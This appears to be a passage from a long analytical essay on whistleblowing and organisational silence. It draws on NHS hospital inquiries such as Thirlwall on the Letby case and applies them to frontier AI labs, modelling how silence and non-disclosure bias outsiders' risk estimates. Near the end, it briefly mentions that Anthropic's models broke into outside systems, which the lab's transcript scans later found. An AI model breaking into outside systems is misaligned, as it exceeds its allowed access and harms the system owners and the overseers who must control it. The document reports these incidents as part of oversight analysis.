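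Meanwhile, outsiders had an inspection report from the CQC, which rated the hospital "good" in summer 2016. Its inspectors had visited that February and March, as one of them confirmed in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *14 November 2024* (2024) transcript. Thirlwall found that the CQC had failed to consider the data and ask the right questions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). She also thought the Royal College should have realised at once that this was a matter for the police. Tony Chambers, the chief executive at the time, told the health-service magazine HSJ that he was not aware that the consultants had raised any concerns with the inspectors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and they could have told the inspectors without his knowing.

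The concern also changed as it moved up the hospital hierarchy. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024) records that a risk register from July 2016 described the risk from the neonatal unit as "Potential damage to reputation". This is a worse kind of structural secrecy than leaving out a caveat, because someone who read only the register would have learned of a danger to the hospital instead of a danger to babies.

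Ham, who has served on the boards of several NHS organisations, says that the board discussed the deaths a number of times and accepted the executives' plans at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016. One non-executive director disagreed, thinking that Letby might endanger patients even under supervision. He raised this with the director of nursing, but the other directors seem to have supported the chair. The parents remained uninformed for years.

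According to Ham, Thirlwall found that the senior executives acted to protect the hospital's reputation. Police are investigating whether there was corporate manslaughter at the hospital and gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers, so a court may later hear the managers' side in more detail.

### The four cases compared

| Hospital | What staff knew | Whom they told, and what happened to them | What outsiders saw | Length of gap | What closed it |
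|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | From about 1989, that many babies were dying after heart surgery | Chief executive, senior doctors, a government official. Bolsin got a rebuke and later emigrated | An officially chosen national centre | About 4½ years from the 1990 letter | A child's death and an outside review in early 1995 |
| Mid Staffordshire | From about 2005, neglect on the wards. By 2007, falsified waiting times | Managers, through incident reports and complaints. Colleagues threatened Donnelly | Foundation trust status in 2008, but a mortality ratio of 127 in 2007 | About 1½ years from Donnelly's complaint, four years from the start of the period | Mortality data, a relatives' campaign, the Healthcare Commission's report |
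| Shrewsbury and Telford | Bullying, poor teamwork, late calls for senior help. No clear first date | Mostly unclear. Some staff later withdrew evidence from the review | A "good" maternity rating and a low caesarean rate | Well over a decade | Two bereaved couples |
| Countess of Chester | From July 2015, a rise in deaths and a suspicion about one nurse | Nursing manager, then executives. The consultants had to apologise | A "good" rating in 2016 | About 22 months | The hospital's call to the police in May 2017 |

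The lengths of time are only roughly comparable. Bristol and Chester have a dated warning or observation to count from, but Shrewsbury doesn't. The end points also differ, since a call to the police comes much earlier in the process than a published report.

In every case, an official body gave the hospital some mark of approval while staff were worried about it. The approvals may have been fair assessments of what they covered. Monitor focused largely on finance and governance, and CQC inspectors cover many departments in a few days. But a patient who read "good" would have thought the hospital was safe.

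Statistics gave a better warning than ratings did. The deaths in Bristol were in two sets of national data, Stafford's mortality ratio was public, and anyone with the Chester unit's figures could see the increase in deaths. In all three hospitals, the figures matched the staff's concerns. Either was fairly easy to explain away on its own, because a ratio can reflect bad coding and a worried doctor can be mistaken, but it would have been much harder to explain away both together.

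### Staff spoke, and managers did not act

Senior doctors at Chester repeatedly complained to executives about one of the most serious things that can happen in a hospital, and Roylance received a complaint by letter. These cases differ from Morrison and Milliken's model of organizational silence, in which managers hear few complaints and conclude that all is well. An anonymous hotline would only have repeated what staff had already told them.

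The theory still applies to these hospitals, because staff tend to stop raising concerns when concerns go unheard. In the simple model from the previous section, an employee speaks if *p* × *B* exceeds *C*. A nurse at Stafford who watched Donnelly file a hundred reports would have lowered her estimate of *p*, the chance that speaking changes anything. When she heard about the threats, she would have raised her estimate of *C*, the cost. Both changes would have been reasonable. Employees sometimes believe that speaking up is dangerous or futile because they have seen what happened when a colleague tried it.

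People can also speak up to one audience and stay silent with another. Bolsin told many colleagues, but nobody told Joshua Loveday's parents about the meeting the night before his operation. The Chester consultants pressed the executives for months, yet left it to the hospital to call the police. The reporting rate therefore has to be stated separately for each audience. For the suspicion about Letby, it eventually reached 100% for the executives but was zero for the families for a long time.

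Among the managers who didn't act, Wisheart, at least, had a personal stake. Others seem to have treated the concern as a dispute between colleagues. At Chester the dispute was between the consultants and a well-liked nurse, the sort of conflict a grievance procedure exists to settle. Such a procedure can establish that doctors treated a nurse unfairly, but this has little bearing on whether babies are safe. Managers were also remote from the work. Hits Radio reports Thirlwall's finding that they had almost no contact with the neonatal unit, and *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) quotes her on "a gulf between hospital leadership and clinicians".

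In one of her 17 recommendations, in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, Thirlwall asks NHS England to write a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a healthcare professional may have deliberately harmed a patient. The protocol must make clear that managers have to act immediately on any concern raised in good faith, whether or not they believe it and even if the person raising it is uncertain. The only exception is for concerns that are obviously irrational or malicious, and the manager has to record that judgement.

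This rule removes the discretion that the Chester executives used. Some innocent staff will also be investigated, and probably moved away from patients temporarily, because of a colleague's mistaken hunch. That is a real drawback, but the rule at least makes it fairly clear who has failed if no one acts. Thirlwall also wants boards to monitor all deaths of babies and children, and every trust to have a set route for reporting worrying trends to senior management.

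Ham thinks she was too lenient on the board. Kennedy and Francis both criticised the boards of the hospitals they investigated, whereas she criticised the Chester executives and offered no remedy for the board's failings. He admits that non-executive directors have a hard job. They typically work three or four days a month, often lack clinical expertise, and depend on the executives for information and advice. If the executives have already decided that a concern is unfounded, they will probably describe it to the directors that way.

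### Would it have looked so clear at the time?

Hindsight makes the warnings in these reports look more obvious than they were. The managers at Chester have a reasonable case on this point. According to Private Eye, they point out that the Royal College's reviewers heard that Letby was enthusiastic, capable and committed, and that the consultants' allegation rested on her being on shift for each death and a "gut feeling". Chambers adds that a team from several professions, including someone from the regional neonatal network, reviewed the deaths in early 2016 and found no theme common to all, although some themes occurred in more than one.

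The number of deaths was also less conclusive than it looks. If 150 neonatal units each averaged three deaths a year, and deaths occurred independently, each unit would have about a 1.2% chance of eight or more deaths in a year, so about two units would have such a year by luck alone. If the average were two, which may be closer given that Chester's previous maximum was three, the chance would fall to about 0.1%, and luck would produce one such unit about every six years. Eight deaths were a very good reason to look for a cause, but the number didn't show what the cause was.

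Hindsight is a strong objection to the claim that managers should have known Letby was a murderer, but a much weaker one to the claim that they should have had someone competent and independent investigate, which required only that they take the possibility seriously. Even someone who believes Letby is innocent has reason to think they should have investigated promptly, since the evidence would have been fresher and the investigation might have cleared her or found problems in the unit's care.

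This objection applies less to the other cases. Bolsin wrote his letter in 1990, before most of the excess deaths that Kennedy counted, and Donnelly filed her reports while the neglect was happening. But even there, it would help to know how many other alarming letters and reports managers received that turned out to be false alarms. If Roylance got forty a year, his failure to see the importance of Bolsin's letter is easier to understand.

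### Inquiries study only disasters

These four cases cannot show how often managers ignore staff, because the government doesn't order an inquiry into a hospital where a doctor raised a concern and the chief executive dealt with it. Perhaps most managers listen, and these four hospitals were exceptionally bad.

The way inquiries are selected may also exaggerate how often staff speak up in failing hospitals. A doctor who warns people leaves letters behind and may eventually attract attention, while a hospital where everybody stays silent may never get an inquiry. Suppose staff speak up in 100 of 200 failing hospitals and stay silent in the rest. If the chance of an inquiry is 20% where staff speak up and 5% where they stay silent, there will be 25 inquiries, and 20 of them will find that staff spoke up. Readers who generalized from these inquiries would conclude that staff speak up in 80%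 of failing hospitals, when the true figure is 50%.

This probably matters most for Bristol and Chester, where doctors' persistence did much to expose the problem. Bereaved families and mortality data played a larger part at Stafford and Shrewsbury, where the inquiries found the most fear and resignation. Four hospitals are far too few to prove anything, but we would expect this pattern if selection were at work.

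The inquiries show that senior, respected professionals can warn the right people repeatedly and in writing for years without effect, even when children are dying and a regulator has recently visited.

### What carries over to AI labs

Hospitals have several protections that AI labs lack. Deaths leave a record whether or not the hospital wants one, and a coroner, an independent judicial officer, investigates sudden or unexplained ones. Hospitals also collect incident reports, although staff leave many incidents out. If the engineer at the AI lab hadn't tested how often her company's model refused dangerous requests, no registry would have shown that it refused only 80% of them.

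Doctors also hold licences, and their regulator, the General Medical Council, struck off both Wisheart and Roylance, although Roylance had been working as a manager. Doctors have a professional duty to act when they think patients are at risk, and can cite that duty when a manager tells them to stop raising a concern. AI researchers need no licence, so no comparable body can discipline one who hides a bad result or support one who reports it.

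The role of families may be an even bigger difference between hospitals and AI labs. A bereaved parent knows that something terrible has happened and may spend years finding out why. When a safeguard fails in a lab's internal test, nobody outside has been harmed yet, so they have no reason to start asking questions. By the time there are victims, the harm could be very large. These differences suggest that a similar gap could last longer at a lab than it did at these hospitals.

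AI labs keep far more complete records of what their models do than hospitals keep of what happens at a bedside. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents it had missed, while the Thirlwall Inquiry had to rely heavily on people's memories of events eight or nine years earlier. But the labs' records help outsiders only if outsiders can access them.

Managers at AI companies seem likely to behave the same way, since nothing about the behaviour is specific to medicine. Suppose the engineer does report her 80%. Her manager, who has promised a launch date, asks the colleague who designed the original test to look into it. He replies that the test follows standard practice, which is true, and the manager considers the matter closed. If an outside evaluator visits the following month and nobody mentions the second test, the evaluator may approve the release in good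 faith, as the CQC did at Chester. A version of Thirlwall's protocol would help by requiring the manager to pass the result to someone independent, whether or not the manager believes it.

It would also have to work much faster, because the 22 months at Chester would be long enough for a lab to release several generations of models.

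## How does silence bias an outsider's estimate of risk?

Patients at the Countess of Chester heard nothing from the worried consultants, so they had little reason to avoid the hospital. People outside an AI lab are in a similar position when no employee has complained in public. The employees may have no concerns, or they may have concerns they are withholding. Their silence is some evidence that the lab is safe, but it is strong evidence only if a serious problem would probably have become public.

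### How reassuring is it to hear nothing?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim when new evidence arrives. The revised probability depends on the probability before the evidence, called the prior, and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true compared with if it were false.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs, 200 have a serious safety problem that their staff know about, so an outsider's prior for any one lab is 20%. Someone tells the public at 60% of these 200 labs, and someone raises a false alarm at 5% of the other 800. The public then hears about 120 real problems and 40 false alarms, and hears nothing from the remaining 840 labs. Of those 840, 80 have a serious problem, so hearing nothing from a lab roughly halves the estimate, to about 9.5%.

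Now suppose staff go public at only 10% of the labs with a serious problem. The public hears nothing from 940 labs, and 180 of them (about 19%) have a serious problem. This is barely below the prior, so hearing nothing is almost worthless as evidence.

An outsider who assumes that 60% of problems become public, when only 10% do, will estimate the risk at a quiet lab as 9.5% instead of 19%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias occurs with others. She may believe nothing false about the lab's technology and still underestimate the risk because she overestimates how freely its staff talk. The engineer who took her colleagues' silence in the launch meeting for agreement made a similar mistake.

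The rule is shorter in terms of odds. The updated odds of a problem are the prior odds, 1 to 4, multiplied by the probability of hearing nothing if there is a problem, divided by the probability of hearing nothing if there isn't. This ratio of probabilities is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, in the first case and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, in the second. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

### What a single report is worth

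The reporting rate also affects how much a report should raise an outsider's estimate. If insiders report 60% of real problems, the public hears 120 true reports and 40 false ones, so a report raises the estimate to 75%. If they report 10%, the public hears 20 true reports and the same 40 false ones, so a report raises the estimate to 33%.

In the second calculation, a report is less convincing when it comes from a lab where people rarely speak, because the calculation assumes that whatever keeps people quiet about real problems has no effect on false alarms. But someone who expects to lose her job for speaking will probably check her evidence first, and a person with only a vague suspicion may say nothing. If false alarms also fall, from 5% to 1%, there are 20 true reports and 8 false ones, and the estimate after a report is 71%.

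| Real problems that come out | False alarms at labs without a problem | Estimate after hearing nothing | Estimate after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 71% |

If an outsider knows the correct row of this table, she will be wrong about many individual labs, but her estimates will average 20%, the true share of labs with a problem. Silence makes her less certain, but it doesn't bias her estimates unless she uses the wrong row.

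An outsider also can't tell which situation she faces by counting reports. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models an authority that relies on a potential whistleblower to report misbehavior, while the suspect can threaten to retaliate if the authority steps in. If the authority responds too readily to reports, the suspect can target threats more efficiently, and the whistleblower stays silent. So if a lab's staff stop complaining, the lab may have improved or the threats may have become more effective.

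### Many insiders can stay silent together

People often reply that a frontier lab has so many employees that one of them would surely say something. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, expressed this intuition as a formula. If each of *N* insiders has a probability *p* of exposing a secret in any year, the chance that it is exposed within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men's syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI.

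With 1,000 insiders, Grimes's formula gives a secret an even chance of lasting about three years at the highest of these rates and about 170 years at the lowest, although he concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. Even three years is a long time in AI. His estimates of *p* are also rough, because he deliberately counted far more people as insiders than probably knew the secret, which makes *p* too low, but could only use secrets that came out, which makes it too high. Frederic Whitehurst, the chemist who exposed the FBI case, had first written hundreds of letters to his superiors.

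The formula's more important weakness is that it treats each insider's decision as independent. Suppose twenty people know about a problem and each speaks with a probability of 5%, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Now suppose that half the time something silences all twenty, and the rest of the time each speaks with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Each person's overall probability of speaking is still 5%, but the chance that at least one speaks falls to 44%.

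The gap becomes much wider with more insiders. If 200 people know and decide independently, someone is almost certain to speak. But if a shared cause silences everyone half the time, the chance that anyone speaks can't exceed 50%, however many people know. With the same 20% prior and 5% rate of false alarms, an outsider who hears nothing and assumes independence would put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, when the correct figure is about 12%.

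Insiders' silence can easily have a shared cause. Everyone at a company may have signed the same NDA, own company shares, or have heard the same story about a colleague who criticised a launch and missed a promotion. Insiders may also wait for each other to speak. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, analyse a potential abuser with several potential victims. In their model, when the punishment is large relative to the benefit of the crime, each victim has more reason to report if others do. This need to coordinate can make the reports almost uninformative, and one of their remedies is a smaller punishment.

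Insiders can also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if one person makes a sacrifice. In theory, it can make a secret less likely to come out when more insiders know it. Suppose the person who speaks loses a fifth of what each insider gains from the disclosure. In the standard equilibrium, each of two insiders speaks with a probability of 80%, and there is a 4% chance that neither does. With twenty insiders, each speaks with a probability of only 8%, and the chance that nobody does rises to 18%.

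Laboratory results are more encouraging. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals did volunteer less often in larger groups, but larger groups were still more likely to have at least one volunteer.

An insider's motives may also affect whether they speak up. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, ran an experiment in which one player divided a pot of money and only some of the other players knew its size. These insiders stood to gain by revealing that a pot was small, since the uninformed players might otherwise reject a fair offer, but only altruism could explain revealing that it was large. An earlier version of the paper reports that insiders left it to others to reveal the pot's size when their motives were altruistic, but not when they expected to gain money. This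 is bad news for AI safety, because someone who warns the public about a dangerous model usually gains nothing by it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have at least partly moral motives.

The number of insiders still matters somewhat. The philosopher Charles Pigden, whom *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if defectors would lose little and gain much. If a secret would be defectible and nobody has defected, there is good reason to doubt that it exists. For an AI lab, this means asking what an employee would lose by talking before counting the employees.

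### When a company publishes nothing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most public information about AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Outsiders therefore also have to interpret what a company leaves out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a company that publishes nothing must have the worst possible news.

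Suppose five labs have run the same test, and their models refuse 99%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of dangerous requests. Outsiders know the five scores but not which lab has which. If no lab publishes, outsiders will assume each scored the average, about 90%. The lab with 99% therefore gains by publishing. The average for the other four is then 87.5%, so the lab with 95% publishes too. That lowers the average for the remaining three to 85%, so the lab with 90% publishes. The lab with 85% then publishes to avoid being confused with the lab with 80%, whose score outsiders can now infer even if it stays silent. This process is called unraveling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same steps for companies in general. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) applies the idea to a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds about a product is unfavourable.

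Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list the assumptions: disclosure is verifiable and free, the manager always has the information, and outsiders know that the manager has it. The last assumption is the most doubtful at AI labs.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm their company's business. His explanation was that outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has anything to disclose. Although a company can prove that it got a certain result, it can hardly prove that it never ran the test. Some managers with bad news can therefore pass for managers with no news, which Duke University's slides call the "benefit of doubt".

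Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and 75 labs out of 100 have run the test. Labs scoring above 33 will publish and the others will not. Of the 50 labs that publish nothing, 25 never ran the test and would average 50, and 25 scored below 33 and average about 17. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they assign all 50 labs their combined average, 33. A lab that scored 10 therefore looks better if it stays silent. If only half of all labs had run the test, the cut-off would rise to 41, because a larger share of the silent labs would never have run it.

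If the engineer never mentions her 80% to her managers, her company is in the same position as a lab that never ran the second test. The more staff keep from their managers, the less outsiders can infer from what the company leaves out. A company may also benefit from not looking for problems. A lab could remove much of this doubt by publishing a list of every test it has run, even without the results, because readers would then know which results were missing.

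Outside reviews can have the same weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options for how much the public learns from evaluators who work inside a lab. The most secretive option is not to disclose that the assessment took place. Developers might be more willing to host evaluators on those terms, but outsiders couldn't tell a lab with a bad review from a lab with no review. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they rated had committed to letting external evaluators report independently and without suppression.

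Disclosure can also be costly, as when a result would help a competitor or an attacker. In the classic models, companies with moderately good news keep quiet too, because publishing it isn't worth the cost. Recent models differ on how much this matters. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can still occur despite such costs, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly likely. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models companies that differ in how recent their information is. In that model, however, any cost of certifying information rules out full disclosure, and companies with old information say nothing.

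*Silence is Safest* examines another exception, in which a company may be unsure what its audience wants. A high score on a test of hacking ability might impress customers and alarm regulators. A lab that withholds the score could therefore be hiding good news or bad news, depending on the audience.

Even when outsiders ought to be suspicious of silence, they may not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal a private number to others, who then guessed it. Participants with favourable numbers revealed them and those with unfavourable numbers often did not, but many guessers were too trusting about the hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow AI labs probably make the same mistake, because withheld test results rarely come out later and so they get little such feedback.

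### Why an open lab can look worse than a secretive one

Suppose an open lab has 10 serious problems in a year and the public learns about 60% of them. A secretive lab has 30 and the public learns about 10%. An outsider who counts known problems will find six at the open lab and three at the secretive one, and will conclude that the open lab is twice as dangerous, though it had a third as many problems. This reversal happens whenever the secretive lab has more problems but the labs' disclosure rates differ by a larger factor than their problem counts.

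AI companies seem to differ a lot in openness. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' commitments to share evaluation results, giving Anthropic 77%, Google DeepMind 43%, and at least one company 0%. Anthropic also admitted the lapse in its bioweapon filters, but we can't tell from this whether it is more or less careful than a company that has admitted nothing.

Silence may distort risk estimates most where accuracy matters most, because dangerous workplaces can also be the ones where people report least. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that accidents were more likely to go unreported where supervisors did less to enforce safety. If AI labs are similar, the labs with the most problems will also hide the largest share of them. This is a problem for regulators as well as journalists.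 Government regulators in England, for example, used incident reports to assess how safe hospitals were, according to Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

Secrecy at some companies can also make openness less worthwhile for the rest. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about working conditions. About 57% of US employees were definitely or probably bound by an NDA in 2017. When NDAs are common, job seekers give little weight to the absence of complaints about an employer. A company that gives up its NDAs then suffers the full harm from whatever its staff say, but still can't credibly show that it is a good place to work. Improving conditions also attracts fewer recruits than it otherwise would, so companies improve them less. There is some evidence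 that NDAs suppress complaints, since several studies found that employees disclosed more negative information after US states restricted NDAs.

The same could happen with safety. If the public can't tell a careful lab from a quiet one, the careful lab gets less credit for its work. A lab that wants credit has to publish something a careless lab couldn't easily imitate, such as a report that an outside evaluator controls.

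### How outsiders can overestimate the risk

So far, silence has mostly made labs look too safe, but it can also make them look too dangerous, because satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist.

Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 safety staff are alarmed and 90 are not. If each alarmed employee has a 20% chance of speaking publicly and each contented one has a 2% chance, the public will hear from about two of each. An outsider who treats these four people as typical will think half the staff are alarmed, when only a tenth are. Whether outsiders overestimate alarm in this way depends on what staff risk by speaking. Sockin and Sojourner (2023), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that negative information about employers is the most valuable to job seekers and the riskiest for workers to supply. If that risk cuts the alarmed employees' rate to 1%, while contented ones post happily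 about their jobs at a rate of 20%, the public will hear, on average, from 180 contented employees for every alarmed one.

Reassuring facts can also be confidential, so a company with a good answer to a damaging story may be unable to give it. Suppose the engineer leaks her 80% figure, and the company finds that her script had a bug and the true figure is 99%. To convince sceptics, the company might have to publish the messages she used, which could help an attacker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* weighs the risks of disclosing even information about safety mitigations, which is often the most reassuring information a lab could publish.

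Some outsiders also overcorrect, treating a lack of complaints as a sign of guilt once they learn that a lab's staff are afraid to speak. In the earlier example of 1,000 labs, if staff never revealed a real problem, the quiet labs would include all 200 with a problem and 760 without one. The estimate for a quiet lab would then be 21%, hardly above the prior of 20%. When staff are afraid to speak, outsiders have reason to ignore the lack of complaints, but almost never a reason to think the lab is worse than average.

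Evidence about why the staff are quiet can change an outsider's estimate. Suppose 60% of labs with a serious problem made departing employees sign away the right to criticise them, and only 30% of other labs did. Learning that a lab did this would then raise the estimated chance that it has a serious problem from 20% to 33%. But the evidence would be the contract, not the silence, and outsiders would need some reason to think that labs with problems use such contracts more often.

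Overcorrecting for silence distorts the average risk estimate less than trusting silence too much. In the example, an outsider who assumes that 60% of problems come out when only 10% do will give all 1,000 labs an average risk of about 13%, well below the true 20%. If she assumes 10% when 60% do, her average is about 21%, because she overestimates the risk at quiet labs but takes actual reports too lightly, and the two errors nearly cancel. They don't cancel for any particular lab, though, and taking a true report too lightly could be very harmful.

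### When outsiders can tell which way they are wrong

The direction of the error is clearest for a simple count. If a lab has confirmed four serious incidents, it has had at least four, so anyone who takes four as the total can only err by being too low. An outsider who is reassured by a lack of complaints will also estimate the risk too low if staff speak less freely than she assumes. When she learns this, she should raise her estimate, but not above what it was before she treated the silence as evidence. Conversely, if alarmed staff are more willing to talk to journalists, anyone who judges a whole lab by the people who do will usually overestimate how alarmed its staff are.

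The direction of the bias is much less clear when a company withholds information for reasons mostly unrelated to whether it is good or bad news. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment are an example, because they removed what could help competitors rather than whatever looked dangerous. But evidence that AI greatly speeds up research would be both especially useful to competitors and especially worrying. Such redactions should mainly make a reader less certain, and perhaps slightly more worried.

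Outsiders usually don't know the reporting rates. If insiders publicly report between 10% and 60% of real problems, and between 1% and 5% of labs without a problem face a false alarm, then the estimated chance of a problem is between 9% and 19% after silence and between 33% and 94% after a report. Researchers can sometimes estimate how much goes unreported, and lab records that later become public can show what outsiders missed. But once someone has made a specific allegation, investigating it is usually more useful than arguing about how often people at that lab speak up.

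## How can the unreported share be estimated?

An outsider who applies Bayes' rule to a lab's silence needs to know how often its staff report problems, but she can't count the problems they didn't report. Researchers in medicine, accounting, ecology and survey design have faced the same difficulty, and four of their methods could in principle work for AI labs. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate of the unreported share for an AI lab, so the existing results all come from other settings.

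### Auditing the same events

The most direct method is to have independent reviewers look for problems in a sample of records and then check how many of those problems staff had reported.

The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated the unreported share of patient harm in American hospitals in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It had drawn a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the records that suggested possible harm and found 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these cases, and only 40 were in their incident reporting systems. HHS OIG estimated that the systems captured about 14% of harm, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 18%.

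Even among the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability, staff reported only 2. They reported all five falls that injured a patient, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Falls therefore made up 12.5% of the reports but less than 2% of the harm, and a manager who relied on the reports would have greatly overestimated their share of it.

Administrators attributed most of the missing reports to staff not thinking they had anything to report, rather than to staff withholding a concern. They gave this explanation for 62% of all the events, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. If staff had reported all of those as well, the capture rate would have risen only to 38%. However, the administrators were guessing at other people's reasons about two years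 later, and they may have been more comfortable blaming misunderstanding than fear.

An earlier study, *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), found an even lower rate. It examined the records of 795 patients at three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. With the Global Trigger Tool, nurses or pharmacists search a patient's chart for clues, such as an antidote or an abnormal lab result, and a doctor confirms whether harm occurred. The tool found 354 harmful events. An automated check of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4, or about 1% of the total. At one hospital, where a more exhaustive review served as a benchmark, the trigger tool had identified 95% of the patients harmed, and voluntary reports had identified none.

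The gap between 1% and 14% probably has several causes. The studies covered different hospitals and years, and HHS OIG also counted specialised systems such as infection logs. Still, two careful studies of American hospitals differ by a factor of more than ten, which is a reason for caution in applying a hospital figure to AI labs.

In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* studied patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals captured 94 of the 266 harmful events (35%) and missed 49%, while the other 16% were unclear. The increase from 14% doesn't show that staff report more than they used to, because the new study counted any kind of surveillance, and hospitals most often caught events by reviewing records or monitoring patients. Hospital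 staff thought that only 8% of the missed events should have been captured, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

The follow-up also measured whether hospitals reported the events they had captured to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that they reported 5. The sample of 15 is small, but it provides a rare measurement of how often hospitals did not report events they knew about.

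An audit measures the reporting rate correctly only if the reviewers find every problem. Suppose 100 problems occur, 80 leave a trace in the records, and staff report 14 of those 80. The auditors will calculate a reporting rate of 17.5% instead of 14%, because they miss the 20 problems that left no trace. An audit can also understate the reporting rate. Neither hospital study limited itself to preventable harm, so some of the "missing" reports concerned events that staff could reasonably have seen as bad luck.

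To audit an AI lab, an outsider would need a random sample of its transcripts, test results and internal messages, as well as its log of the concerns staff had raised. In late 2026 the labs had most of this material, but none of it was public. Evaluators with employee-like access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, were probably the closest to being able to do such an audit. If the engineer ran her second test on the company's computers, they could find it fairly easily and then ask whether anyone above her had heard about the 80% figure.

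Anthropic's search for cases in which its models broke into outside systems is a very rough example. The first scan found three of the four serious incidents now known, or 75%, but with so few incidents the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. Anthropic also did both searches itself, and the result reflects how well its scan worked rather than how freely its staff spoke.

### A scandal that forces scrutiny

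Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the scrutiny that followed a scandal to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, and they all needed new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to distrust the old accounts, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched for fraud at these companies.

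They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is *f* × *d*. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share caught there is simply *f*. Dividing the first by the second leaves *d*:

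*d* = (share caught among other companies) / (share caught among former Andersen clients)

The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. For frauds exposed by auditors, the published figures imply 7 cases in the first group (2.0%) and 14 in the second (0.6%), so *d* is about 29%. The paper repeats the calculation for three other kinds of misconduct:

| What counts as a case | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
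|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, except for clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US markets regulator, the SEC | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues pool the first two rows because new auditors were most likely to catch those cases. Their best estimate is that 33% of corporate fraud is detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. On this estimate, about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected, and roughly 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

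Some of these estimates, such as the 29% in the first row, depend on very few cases. Two fewer frauds among the Andersen clients would have raised that estimate to 41%. The restatements are much more numerous and give a similar answer.

Andersen's clients may have committed more fraud than other companies, in which case *d* is too low. The evidence against this is fairly good. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded. The ratio was then close to 1 for SEC releases and restatements. It was 0.63 for shareholder lawsuits, which is not significantly different from 1, but with only 53 cases this isn't very reassuring.

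Other departures from the assumptions would make *d* too high. The new auditors surely missed some frauds, and Enron probably made auditors more careful with all their clients. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound.

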